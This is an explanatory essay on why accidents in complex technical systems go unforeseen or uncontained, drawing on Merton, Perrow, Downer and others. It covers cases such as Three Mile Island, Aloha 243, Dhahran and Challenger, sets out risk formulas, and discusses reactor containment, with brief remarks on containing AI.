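# Unintended Consequences and Containability: Why Accidents in Complex Technical Systems Exceed Their Designers' Expectations

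## What is the difference between an unforeseen harm and an uncontained one?

Nuclear reactors, airliners, drilling rigs, power grids and large software networks sometimes do harm that their designers never considered. Sociologists have mostly studied this as a failure of foresight, asking why people who know a system well still miss some of the ways it can go wrong. Engineers have focused more on containment, which means keeping the damage small once something has gone wrong. Both concerns have since extended to software, including AI agents (AI models that use software tools to complete tasks, often over many steps).

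A harm is unforeseen if it is of a kind, or happens in a way, that the designers did not list when they built the system. It is uncontained if it goes beyond a limit someone had set for it, such as the fence of a power station or the computers of a single customer. A harm can be one without the other, and there are well-known accidents for all four combinations of foreseen or unforeseen and contained or uncontained.

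| | The harm stayed within limits | The harm passed the limits |
|---|---|---|
| The designers expected it | An engine fails at take-off. The crew has trained for this, climbs away on the remaining power and lands. | Deepwater Horizon, 2010. An oil well blew out, a hazard against which the rig had a dedicated shut-off device, and oil ran into the Gulf of Mexico for nearly three months. |
| The designers did not expect it | Three Mile Island, 1979. An unplanned-for combination of small failures melted part of a reactor core, and the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material. | CrowdStrike, 2024. A faulty update from a security company crashed millions of Windows computers around the world. |

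Airlines expect engines to fail sometimes. Crews rehearse the failure in simulators, and the aircraft can climb on its remaining power, so the passengers may suffer nothing worse than an unplanned landing. In that case, foreseeing the failure helped people contain the harm. Oil drillers also knew that wells could blow out, but knowing this did not stop the oil from escaping.

The classification of these accidents is open to dispute. Nobody had written down the exact sequence of events on the Deepwater Horizon in advance, but by that standard every accident is unforeseen. A more useful standard is whether the designers had listed the hazard and provided some protection against it, as they had for a blowout. Whether an accident was contained depends on where the limit is drawn. Three Mile Island counts as contained because little radioactive material reached the public, but it would count as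 uncontained if the limit were the owner's finances, since the owner lost the reactor.

### Unanticipated and unintended

The sociologist Robert K. Merton took up the question of foresight in a 1936 article, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". Averill, in the encyclopedia entry *Unintended Consequences*, counts him among the first to analyse the subject systematically. His article is best known for a list of reasons why people fail to anticipate what their actions will bring about. Mica (2015), in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, describes these as cognitive limits and counts five of them:

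1. Ignorance, which includes the case where so many factors interact that nobody could work out the result.
2. Error, for instance the assumption that a procedure which worked last time will work again under different conditions.
3. What Merton called the "imperious immediacy" of interests. People want the direct result so much that they do not look at the others.
4. Basic values. People do what their principles require and do not weigh what follows from it.
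5. Public predictions. A forecast changes how people behave, and the change makes the forecast wrong.

Merton was writing about social action, and the last item has no obvious counterpart inside a machine, though a published safety record may well make operators less careful. The other four apply fairly easily to engineering. More research helps with ignorance, but it does much less for a project team that already has the relevant study and a launch date to meet, which is closer to Merton's third item. Averill adds that Merton also took account of scarce time and energy, and of the need to act before the uncertainties are resolved. An incomplete list of hazards therefore need not be a sign of carelessness. Engineers who spend time on improbable failures have less time for probable ones, so at some point it is sensible to stop adding to the list.

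Merton was particularly interested in formal organisations because they tend to state their purposes and procedures explicitly. The purposes and procedures of engineered systems also tend to be explicit, often more so. A reactor or an aircraft comes with documents that record what its designers thought could happen, so after an accident an investigator can check whether they had anticipated it. A looser social process, such as the growth of a city, may have no such record.

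The title of Merton's 1936 paper uses "unanticipated", whereas most people now say "unintended", which has a different meaning. An intended result is always anticipated, since nobody can aim at an effect without expecting it, but an unintended result may or may not be. People sometimes foresee and accept a harm they do not intend. A doctor who prescribes aspirin for pain does not intend to irritate the patient's stomach, but knows that it may happen and judges the relief worth the risk. A grid operator who cuts off one district to save the rest of the network does not want to leave anyone without power, but expects to do so.

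Merton himself helped blur the difference by treating "unanticipated" and "unintended" as synonyms in his widely read later book, *Social Theory and Social Structure*. From the early 1960s, "unintended" became the more common of the two in social science. Blurring the difference makes a decision look like a surprise. *Unintended by Design*, an essay on technology design, traces how people use the phrase "unintended consequences" to dismiss ethical and political concerns. If the makers of a product did not foresee a harm, an investigator needs to ask whether they looked hard enough. If they foresaw it and went ahead, the investigator needs to ask whether their reasons were good enough and who agreed to bear the risk. Averill notes that what people knew, or should have known, may decide who is legally and morally responsible.

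### Containing a system and containing a technology

Containability, which most of the literature calls "containment", is the degree to which people can keep a running system's effects within a stated limit, whatever goes wrong inside it. They do this with barriers, which are anything that stops or limits harm after a fault has begun. Examples include the steel shell around a reactor, a circuit breaker, and a permission check, where a computer refuses an action that a program has no right to take. A stronger weld on a cooling pipe is not a barrier, because it makes a break less likely but does nothing once the pipe has broken.

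The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes two ways to reduce risk, which are to make a bad event less likely or to reduce its consequences. Designers of nuclear plants combine the two in what they call defence in depth. A University of Idaho textbook describes this as installing redundant and diverse systems, or several barriers, so that events become rarer or do less damage. Writers on the social side of disasters have reached a similar position. Averill cites Sheila Jasanoff, who edited a book on the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, for the view that planning has to cover both anticipating disasters and responding to them. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky leaned towards response and argued for resilient systems that adjust step by step as information comes in.

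Barriers can themselves cause unintended harm. Averill describes how people who wear seat belts may drive less carefully, and uses the historian Edward Tenner's term "Type III errors" for cases where a protective measure creates a new risk. Anyone who adds a barrier therefore has to consider what risks it might create.

"Containment" also has a much wider sense, common in recent writing on AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became head of Microsoft AI, uses it this way in a 2023 book with Bhaskar, *The Coming Wave*. Suleyman and Bhaskar define containment as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". In this sense, society at large contains a whole technology, such as AI or synthetic biology. An excerpt from the book, *Technology's unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?* (Suleyman,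 2023), extends this power to every stage of development and deployment, including the power to stop a technology from spreading in the first place.

One of his examples, the use of chlorofluorocarbons as coolants in refrigerators, shows the difference. The manufacturers did not intend to open a hole in the ozone layer. No single refrigerator did measurable harm, so an engineer who studied one machine for faults would have found nothing to contain. The harm came from the number of refrigerators, and a society that wanted to limit it had to act on the industry.

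Aviation shows that the two kinds of containment can also coexist. In an interview reported in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), Suleyman named today's aircraft as a success for containment and credited a very strict licensing regime, which governs who may build and fly aircraft. A pilot who loses an engine at take-off relies on something narrower, the design of that aircraft and a practised routine, though licensing may well be why the routine exists.

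Some reviewers doubt that anyone could carry out Suleyman's wider project. According to Joint Force Quarterly (2025), his proposals include regulation, more work on technical safety, new models of governance and ownership, and new forms of accountability. Mitcham and Fuchs (2024), in *AI's Wave*, a review for Issues in Science and Technology, find many of them naive. In response to his call for an Apollo programme for AI safety, they cite the economist Richard R. Nelson's distinction between putting a man on the moon, which is daunting, and ending poverty, which is a different type of problem. They think international AI safety is more like ending poverty. They also ask whether any nation or international body could detect and prevent uncontained AI developments, though they acknowledge that regulation in Europe and the United States has begun to put parts of the plan into practice. Worley,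 in Strategic Studies Quarterly, is about as sceptical, and observes that Suleyman's own history of technology contains mostly failed attempts at containment, such as the Ottoman Empire's effort to hold back the printing press.

The objection seems strong against containing a whole technology, partly for a reason David Collingridge gave in 1980. While a technology is still easy to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, and by the time the harms are plain, control is slow and expensive. The objection is much weaker against containing a single running system. A reactor has an operator, a licence and an off switch, and the people responsible can say before they start it what must not get out.

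Suleyman has since used the word in this narrower sense himself. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) asks how people can contain, or "secure and control", an AI system that keeps getting smarter than they are. He distinguishes this from aligning the system, which means making it care enough about humans not to harm them. He adds that neither task is ever finished for a system that keeps improving itself.

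### A formula for both questions

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed a definition that risk analysts still cite. Someone who asks about a risk, they argued, is asking what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers go into a table: Kaplan and Garrick's scenario list has one row for each scenario, with its likelihood and its consequence. To bring barriers in, one splits the likelihood into the frequency with which an accident begins and the chance that the barriers then fail. If the designers have listed $n$ types of accident, the expected harm per year is

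$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i \, p_i \, d_i$$

where $f_i$ is how often accidents of type $i$ begin in a year, $p_i$ is the chance that the barriers fail in such an accident, and $d_i$ is the damage if they do. (Damage that occurs although the barriers hold, such as a ruined reactor inside an intact building, would need a term of its own.) Foresight determines which accidents appear in the sum at all. Containment shows up mainly in $p_i$.

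Nuclear regulators calculate something close to this using probabilistic risk assessment, whose three levels match the three factors fairly well. At Level 1, according to the NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project*, analysts trace how an initial fault could lead to core damage, then add up the frequencies of all the sequences they have found. At Level 2, they assume the core is damaged and estimate how much radioactive material escapes and how fast. The US National Academies report that this level is sometimes called the "containment model". At Level 3, analysts estimate the resulting injuries, deaths and economic losses.

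The estimates become less certain at each level. The NRC considers the uncertainty at Level 1 relatively small because engineers understand a reactor's protective systems well. It is larger at Level 2, where much depends on how violently steam escapes and how the containment structure responds, and largest at Level 3, where even the wind direction matters. The NRC also cautions against reducing the results to a single number, as $H$ does. $H$ can be the same for a small loss every year and an enormous one every ten thousand years. Paté-Cornell, writing for the Hoover Institution, describes a fuller account that gives the probability distribution of the outcomes.

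All of this concerns accidents on the list. Kaplan and Garrick saw the difficulty and extended their definition to cover completeness, the question of whether the list has everything in it. Suppose one lumps all the unlisted accidents together and gives them the subscript $u$. Then

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i \, p_i \, d_i \; + \; f_u \, p_u \, d_u$$

and nobody knows the values in the last term. Leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the nuclear industry, made a complaint of this sort about US reactor studies. The studies considered only damage to the reactor core, the group objected, although the used fuel in a plant's storage pools is also a serious hazard to health. The group has an axe to grind, but on this point the NRC's later work went the same way: its Level 3 project took in the fuel pools, dry storage casks and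 accidents that involve more than one reactor on a site. Additions like these move accidents from the unknown term into the sum. They depend on someone having thought of them.

An invented example shows how much the last term can matter. A plant has two listed accidents. A pump fails once in ten years, the barriers fail in one such case out of a thousand, and the damage is then \$100 million, for an average of \$10,000 a year. A pipe breaks once in a thousand years, the barriers fail one time in fifty, and the damage is \$2 billion, for an average of \$40,000 a year. The listed harm is therefore \$50,000 a year. The plant also has an unlisted accident that would begin once in five hundred years and do \$2 billion of damage. If every barrier is specific to the pump or the pipe, none would stop this accident, so $p_u = 1$ and the unlisted term is \$4 million a year. Making the existing barriers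 ten times as reliable would save \$45,000 a year, about one per cent of the total. A plain, strong shell around the whole plant that failed one time in twenty would cut the unlisted term to \$200,000 a year.

The shell does better only because its action does not depend on what went wrong. It holds steam from a broken pipe, a stuck valve or a fault no engineer has ever described. A barrier that must first recognise the accident does not change $p_u$, however well it handles the accidents it recognises. For example, a filter that blocks only six known dangerous commands will let a seventh dangerous command through.

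## Why do designers fail to foresee some accidents?

Designers may fail to foresee an accident because nobody saw how several small faults could combine, or because the engineering theory they relied on was wrong. Sometimes somebody did know of the danger, but the people in charge did not act on it. Merton's categories of ignorance, error and immediate interests roughly match these causes. The remedies differ a good deal. A designer cannot look up a fact that no engineer has yet discovered, but a known software fault only needs somebody to install the repair.

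### Small faults that combine

The usual example of faults combining is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The reactor had two separate water circuits. One ran through the core at high pressure and carried off the heat. The other took up that heat in the steam generators and became steam for the turbine. A tank known as the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, controlled the pressure in the core's circuit. The official outline is in the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, and the events ran as follows:

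1. At about 4 a.m. the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down automatically and the reactor followed within seconds, but radioactive decay went on heating the core.
2. Pressure in the core's circuit rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, as it should. Thirteen seconds into the accident it should have closed again. It stuck open, and cooling water began to escape.
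3. A light in the control room showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had shut.
4. After two minutes, emergency pumps started to force about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the circuit. The water level in the pressurizer was rising, and the operators had learned never to let the circuit fill up completely, because pressure is then hard to control. They stopped one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.
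5. Water in the core's circuit began to boil, and the steam pushed more water up into the pressurizer, so the level there still looked high. No instrument showed the level over the core itself. The designers had seen no need for one, since in normal running the vessel was always full.
6. The main coolant pumps began to shake, because they were now pumping steam as well as water, and the operators switched them off. The top of the core came out of the water, overheated and partly melted.

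The relief valve leaked for 2 hours and 22 minutes before the operators closed a second valve behind it. By then, some slightly radioactive water had reached a neighbouring building, but the containment held back most of what the core released. The NRC estimates that the two million people around the plant received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray.

No single fault here was remarkable, since valves sometimes stick and indicator lights sometimes mislead. The sociologist Charles Perrow began writing about the accident in the same year, and his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* made it the model for what he called a system accident, or normal accident, in which several failures interact in a way the designers did not anticipate. He thought interactive complexity and tight coupling made a system prone to such accidents. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High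 Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes interactive complexity as the potential for unplanned interactions between parts, leading to events that operators cannot see or immediately understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly changes the others, which leaves little slack or time to intervene.

A system can be complex without being tightly coupled, and the reverse is also possible. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) gives the example of a university, which has many interacting parts but is loosely coupled, so the physics department carries on if sociology fails. An assembly line has steps that follow a simple order, but a stoppage anywhere halts the whole line. Perrow classed nuclear plants and large aircraft as both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, the complexity showed when steam formed elsewhere in the circuit and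 the pressurizer gauge no longer indicated how much water covered the core. The coupling showed in how fast events moved. More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling within the first five minutes.

Some arithmetic explains why careful designers cannot simply check every combination in advance. A system with 1,000 parts has this many pairs and triples:

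$$\binom{1000}{2} = \frac{1000 \times 999}{2} = 499{,}500 \qquad\quad \binom{1000}{3} = \frac{1000 \times 999 \times 998}{6} = 166{,}167{,}000$$

An engineer who spent one minute on each pair would need about four working years, and doing the same for each triple would take nearly 1,400. A good analyst can rule out large groups at once, because most combinations are harmless and many of the parts never affect one another. But the risks from the rare dangerous ones still add up. If every triple had a one-in-a-billion chance each year of failing together and causing an accident, an engineer could reasonably ignore any one of them, yet the plant would have such an accident about once every six years on average. The one-in-a-billion figure is invented and may be far too high for a real plant, but it illustrates Perrow's reasoning that some coincidence becomes likely when enough are possible.

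The same arithmetic explains why he distrusts added safety devices. Adding ten parts to a system of 1,000 creates 10,045 new pairs. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that the builders had added for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Perrow wrote about parts that fail, but Dulac and colleagues point out that parts can also interact badly when all of them work. They cite the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on Mars. As its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals. The software treated these as the sign of landing that its programmers had been told to expect, so it shut down the engines and the lander fell. The legs and the software each performed correctly. Designers will not find this kind of accident by going through a list of parts and asking how each might break.

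Probably nobody could have foreseen the full sequence of the Three Mile Island accident, but the central part of it had already happened. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency cooling. There were no serious consequences. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, by Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, gives a first-hand account of the event, which began almost exactly as the one at Three Mile Island did.

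A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then warned, thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, that operators needed more precise instructions. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in its *Report Of The President's Commission*, found that the warning "fell between the cracks" and could have prevented the accident if the company had heeded it. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and the company had not told its customers. The President's Commission found that the regulator, the NRC, had also disregarded earlier warnings. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), in which the US Congress's auditors reviewed eight investigations, reports that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time and had thought most of them unimportant.

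This is awkward for Perrow's theory, since Three Mile Island is his model case. Downer, who defends the theory, suggests that the same combination of faults might never recur even if the plant ran unchanged for ten thousand years. That could be true of the complete set, which included a maintenance tag hanging over a warning light for two closed valves. But those valves, which cut off the backup water to the steam generators for eight minutes, had no significant effect on the outcome, and the faults that did had occurred together at another plant eighteen months before. Whether the accident was foreseeable therefore depends on how specifically one describes it. The operators needed only the general description, in which a valve sticks open and a rising gauge misleads them into cutting the cooling, and that was available in 1977.

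### A theory that was wrong

Perrow's theory explains little about the accident to Aloha Airlines flight 243. On 28 April 1988 the aircraft, a Boeing 737, was at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when an eighteen-foot length of the cabin's outer shell tore away, leaving passengers strapped to their seats in the open air. One flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the aircraft. A single major part had failed from metal fatigue, which engineers had been studying since the nineteenth century.

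Downer uses the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report to explain why the failure was still a surprise. Boeing had divided the aluminium skin into panels ten inches square, with straps between them to redirect any crack. If the skin tore, a panel would flap open and let the air out gently. For extra safety, the design allowed for a crack up to 40 inches long. Engineers also believed that fatigue cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find one long before it reached that length.

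Boeing had tested these ideas. Its engineers expected the worst tears to come from a broken engine blade, so they drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of fuselage. The skin flapped open safely. To test for fatigue, they pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the number of flights they expected the aircraft to make, and no major cracks appeared. They later retested an old airframe, and the results again matched their calculations.

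The aircraft in Hawaii differed from the test sections in ways the engineers had not thought important. It dated from 1969 and had spent its life in warm, salty air. The glue between its layers of aluminium had not bonded properly, so salt water got in and corroded the metal, which forced the layers apart and strained the rivets. Cracks almost too small to see formed around many rivet holes in the same row. When they joined, they made one crack longer than 40 inches, which the straps could not stop. The belief that cracks grow slowly, which held for a single crack, was wrong for a row of small ones that suddenly joined.

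Downer calls such a case an epistemic accident, meaning one that happens because a technical assumption proves false even though there were good reasons to hold it. He regards these accidents, like Perrow's, as impossible to foresee. But he expects them, unlike Perrow's, to be more common where engineers use new materials or designs, since there is less experience to correct the theory. He also expects them to recur until somebody finds the mistake, because every machine built on the false assumption shares the weakness. The de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, is a good example. In 1954 one broke up and fell into the sea, and investigators could not work out why. Four months later metal fatigue destroyed a second. Engineers recovered the wreckage only after this second accident, and found that the square windows concentrated stress at their corners.

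Engineers also learn something new from an epistemic accident, whereas they learned little about valves from Three Mile Island. After Aloha, the industry changed its understanding of fatigue and its maintenance methods, and Downer reports no similar accident since. He uses this to explain why aircraft makers are so conservative, arguing that they were slow to replace aluminium with composites because they would have lost decades of knowledge about how aluminium fails, much of it learned from crashes.

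Downer argues that nobody could have reliably foreseen the Aloha accident. To rule it out by testing, Boeing would have had to try every combination of climate, age and manufacturing fault, over decades and on many aircraft. This seems right as an argument against testing everything, but it is less convincing for this particular combination, because the industry already knew that some early 737s had imperfections that led to cracks in the skin. An engineer who knew that could have asked how an old, badly bonded aircraft would fare by the sea. The safety board criticised the airline's maintenance, and the airline replied that it had complied with every official requirement.

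Downer accepts that some readers will not count Aloha as an epistemic accident, but says that his argument does not depend on that case. If even the best engineering knowledge is uncertain and some accidents come from mistaken beliefs, then some accidents must come from mistakes that were reasonable at the time. This is hard to deny, but it does not show how common such accidents are, and Downer himself thinks that many accidents, perhaps most, result from avoidable organisational errors. He offers no rule for telling epistemic accidents from avoidable ones, and admits that the lack of one could be convenient for a manufacturer that wants to escape blame.

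### Knowledge that changed nothing

The failure of a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, during the Gulf War did not stem from a gap in theory. The US Army was using Patriots to shoot down Iraqi Scud missiles. On 25 February 1991, the battery failed to track an incoming Scud, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. Another 97 people were wounded, and no Patriots were fired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

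The fault lay in how the software handled time. The system counted in tenths of a second, and one tenth has no exact form in binary, much as one third has none in decimals. The computer stored a value that was about 0.000000095 seconds too small. After a hundred hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, the error came to about 0.34 seconds, long enough for a Scud to travel more than half a kilometre. The battery had been running for over 100 hours without a break, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), so it was looking for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky.

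According to GAO, the Patriot had never before defended against a Scud, and nobody expected it to run continuously for long periods. By February 1991, however, technicians had found the problem and written new software to correct it. The Seattle Times' *Patriot missiles tragic failure might have been averted* (1991) describes Army documents showing that the tape with the new software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, the day before the attack. The battery's computer did not receive it until after the attack. Restarting the computer would also have cleared the accumulated error.

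The people who foresaw this failure were not the ones operating the battery. A 2024 article on military software, *Machine Failing*, says that the specialists gave the repair low priority because they did not believe crews would run the computer for so long without a restart. The article concludes that Dhahran was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, since experts understood the cause and had a remedy. It attributes the failure to the distance between the contractors who wrote the software and the soldiers who used it. It argues that military procurement usually lets soldiers comment on a system only near the end of development, when changing it is slow and expensive.

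According to the article, a better culture or structure within the Army could not have prevented the failure either. That claim is harder to accept. If the Army had asked its crews how long they were running the computers and passed the answer to the specialists, it would have learned that the assumption was false. It could then have ordered a daily restart, without any new software.

At NASA the knowledge was much closer to the people who made the decisions. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986 with seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Vaughan's 1996 book on the launch decision introduced the phrase "normalization of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of warning signs. When engineers observe something outside the expected range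 and nothing terrible follows, they come to treat it as acceptable, and the next, slightly worse observation then looks acceptable too.

Dulac and colleagues add that the joint had a second O-ring as a backup, which helped persuade the decision makers that the shuttle would survive a cold-weather launch even if the main ring failed. When the main ring did fail, its failure led the backup to fail too. They see a similar tolerance of known problems in the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after insulating foam from the fuel tank damaged its wing. NASA had known about falling foam for two decades and had tried unsuccessfully to fix the problem. Schedule pressure also played a part. Before the Columbia accident, NASA's shuttle employees received a screensaver that counted down to a launch needed for the International Space Station.

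Something similar happened on a small scale at Three Mile Island. Under one of the plant's emergency procedures, a temperature of 200°F in the drain pipe below the relief valve meant that the valve was open. But a valve there had been leaking slightly for some time, and the operators were used to readings of about 198°F. When the temperature rose well above 200°F during the accident, they attributed this to leftover heat.

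Vaughan's idea belongs to a tradition that began with the British sociologist Barry Turner in the 1970s. Turner noticed that people had ignored warnings before one disaster after another, and he called disasters "failures of foresight". Downer objects that a warning may look like a warning only afterwards. Complicated machines behave oddly all the time, and most of these oddities do not lead to accidents. The shuttle programme gives his objection some support. According to Dulac and colleagues, the shuttle had a little over 4,000 components of the most critical kinds, and at any time more than 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly with unresolved problems. After almost any shuttle accident, an investigator could have found a waiver that looked like a warning. A manager who grounded the fleet over every waiver would never have launched. The objection does not apply to Dhahran, where technicians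 had recognised the fault and written the repair before anyone died.

### Can Perrow's claim be tested?

Perrow thought that system accidents were inevitable as well as hard to foresee. In a 1982 passage that Downer quotes, he wrote that "the Normal Accident cannot be prevented". By "normal" he meant inevitable, rather than frequent. He did not count Challenger, Chernobyl or the gas leak at Bhopal as normal accidents. He concluded that people should not build complex, tightly coupled systems if an accident in them would be catastrophic.

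Taken literally, the claim that such a system will have an accident sooner or later cannot be refuted, because no date is attached to it. A good safety record settles less than one might hope. If accidents occur at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is

$$P(\text{no accident}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

If accidents occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years falls to about 5 per cent when $\lambda = 3/T$. After 1,000 accident-free years of operation, combined across all plants of one type, an analyst can be fairly confident only that the rate is below about one accident in 333 years of operation. A defender of Perrow can always respond to an accident-free record by saying that the accident has not happened yet.

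The definition also protects the claim from counterexamples, because if an accident turns out to have been preventable, a defender can say that it was never a normal accident. Downer does this with the DC-10 airliner, which had a faulty cargo door latch. Perrow discussed the resulting accidents as normal ones, but Downer reclassifies them on the grounds that a single part was to blame and the accident happened more than once. He may well be right about the latch, but a claim cannot be shown to be wrong if its defenders can reclassify counterexamples in this way. Downer replies to critics that the normal accident is an ideal type, useful for thinking even if people disagree about particular cases. This is a reasonable defence of the concept, but it gives up the claim to predict anything.

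Researchers could test a weaker version of the theory, in which complex, tightly coupled systems have more accidents of this kind than simpler or looser ones for the same amount of use. They would have to score each system for complexity and coupling before looking at its accidents, and then compare rates. Scoring would be difficult because, according to Downer, both properties are qualitative, with few if any objective ways to measure them. Counting parts is not enough, because researchers would also need to know which parts affect one another, and the dangerous links are the ones nobody has noticed. It is also unsettled how the two properties are related. Dulac and colleagues say that tight coupling leads to complexity, but Downer gives the example of an assembly line, which is tightly coupled and simple.

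If researchers judge coupling only after an accident, the argument risks being circular, because a system that has just failed quickly will look tightly coupled to almost anyone.

### The organisations with good records

Researchers centred on the University of California at Berkeley offered apparent counterexamples. Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini, Karlene Roberts and others studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams. They saw organisations doing complex, fast-moving and dangerous work with very few disasters, and called them high-reliability organisations. If some organisations can run such systems safely for decades, accidents in them seem avoidable.

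The researchers attributed the good records to a few habits. Leaders and staff agreed that safety mattered as much as performance. The chain of command was clear, but junior people could act on their own in an emergency. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may call off a landing. The organisations studied near misses and imagined accidents so they could learn before real ones happened. They also duplicated important tasks. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that catches a landing aircraft.

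Dulac and colleagues reply that air traffic control and aircraft carriers are not counterexamples to Perrow's theory, because they are neither complex nor tightly coupled in his sense. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit what passes between them and keep aircraft well apart, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. In peacetime, a carrier can delay its aircraft or send them elsewhere. La Porte and Consolini had themselves written that people in these organisations worked with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". NASA, by contrast, had to fly the space shuttle before engineers fully understood it.

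Dulac and colleagues also doubt that the safety records are good enough to justify the label "highly reliable". Roberts had proposed applying it to any organisation that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any dangerous organisation still in business would meet this test, since one can imagine a failure at every second of the day. They would instead compare accident rates for a given activity over a given period, and note that the rate for carrier landings is relatively high. The Berkeley researchers also observed the carriers in peacetime, when keeping the aircraft safe was the main goal and flying could be stopped for bad weather.

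The reply shows that the Berkeley studies do not refute Perrow, and it gives good reason to doubt that habits learned on a carrier would have saved the shuttle. Its classification of the systems is less convincing. Like Perrow, Dulac and colleagues had no scale for measuring coupling, and they judged these systems to be loosely coupled when everyone already knew that they were fairly safe. They also treat "nearly full" knowledge as if it were perfect, although La Porte and Consolini reported in the same passage that the staff feared "being lulled into supposing they have prepared for every contingency".

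Their account of air traffic control also counts against Perrow's pessimism. Aircraft in a crowded sky could easily have formed a tightly coupled system, but people chose to keep them apart. If designers can choose how tightly a system is coupled, accidents are inevitable only in particular designs, and a different design may do the same job with less risk. Dulac and colleagues make the same point. They argue that Perrow thought safety measures always add complexity because he considered only redundancy, and they list alternatives that make a system simpler.

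They also question the step from "nobody can foresee every accident" to "nobody should build the system". A shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking. Perrow's theory implies that $f_u$, the frequency of unlisted accidents in the earlier formula, will never be zero in a complex, tightly coupled plant. It implies much less about $p_u$, the chance that the barriers then fail. Three Mile Island, Perrow's own model case, supports their objection. The operators misread the accident for more than two hours and much of the core was ruined, but the people living nearby received, on average, a sixth of the dose of a chest X-ray.

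## Can a barrier stop an accident that nobody foresaw?

The lifeboat that Dulac and colleagues use as their example floats just as well whether the ship has hit a rock, caught fire or taken on water through a door that somebody left open. But lifeboats save everyone only if three things are true:

1. The shipbuilder knows the most that the boats will have to carry. A ship has a maximum number of people on board, and the builder can find it without thinking about accidents at all.
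2. The boats still work after whatever sank the ship. If the crew can lower them only with electric winches, a flooded engine room may disable the boats as well as the ship.
3. The ship stays afloat, and fairly level, for long enough to get people off.

Dulac and colleagues rank barriers and other protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They would rather remove the hazard, for instance by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. Nuclear reactor designers can do little of that, because splitting uranium produces radioactive material along with the heat they want. They have to contain the material, and the history of their attempts in the United States is a good test of the lifeboat argument.

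### The building around the reactor

A reactor's containment building is the last of three barriers to radioactive material from a melting core, after the metal tubes around the fuel and the steel vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water. For years the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1975, regarded the building as an independent last line of defence. Walker and Wellock (2010) report in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that experts were confident that the building would prevent a massive release from the smaller, older reactors, even if the core melted through its steel vessel.

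Reactors then grew quickly. In 1963 a utility ordered a 515-megawatt plant for Oyster Creek in New Jersey, and by the end of the decade manufacturers were designing plants of 1,000 megawatts, although nobody had run one much above 200. The containment buildings did not grow in proportion. Utilities also wanted to build closer to cities, and the AEC was fairly receptive to suburban sites. Distance protects people whatever goes wrong inside the plant, and moving closer gave up some of that protection.

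A containment's size matters because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, as the radioactive material in its core decays. In *Containment of a reactor meltdown* (1982), Beyea and von Hippel estimate that this heat could boil hundreds of tonnes of water a day, and that about 300 tonnes of steam would raise the pressure by some ten atmospheres even in a large containment of 60,000 cubic metres. Most containments had a design pressure of three or four atmospheres and might survive a little more than six.

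The ideal gas law gives about the same answer. Three hundred tonnes of steam is $n = 1.67 \times 10^7$ moles, so at a temperature of 450 kelvin (177°C) it adds a pressure of

$$p = \frac{nRT}{V} = \frac{1.67 \times 10^7 \times 8.31 \times 450}{60{,}000} \approx 1.04 \times 10^6 \text{ pascals} \approx 10 \text{ atmospheres}$$

Decay heat is roughly proportional to a reactor's power. If the power doubles and the volume $V$ stays the same, steam reaches any given pressure in about half the time, unless something cools it. The total heat released keeps rising for as long as cooling is missing, so the designer has no fixed maximum to plan for, such as the number of passengers on a ship. No practical building is strong enough to hold the steam indefinitely, so containments have water sprays, pools or compartments full of ice to condense it.

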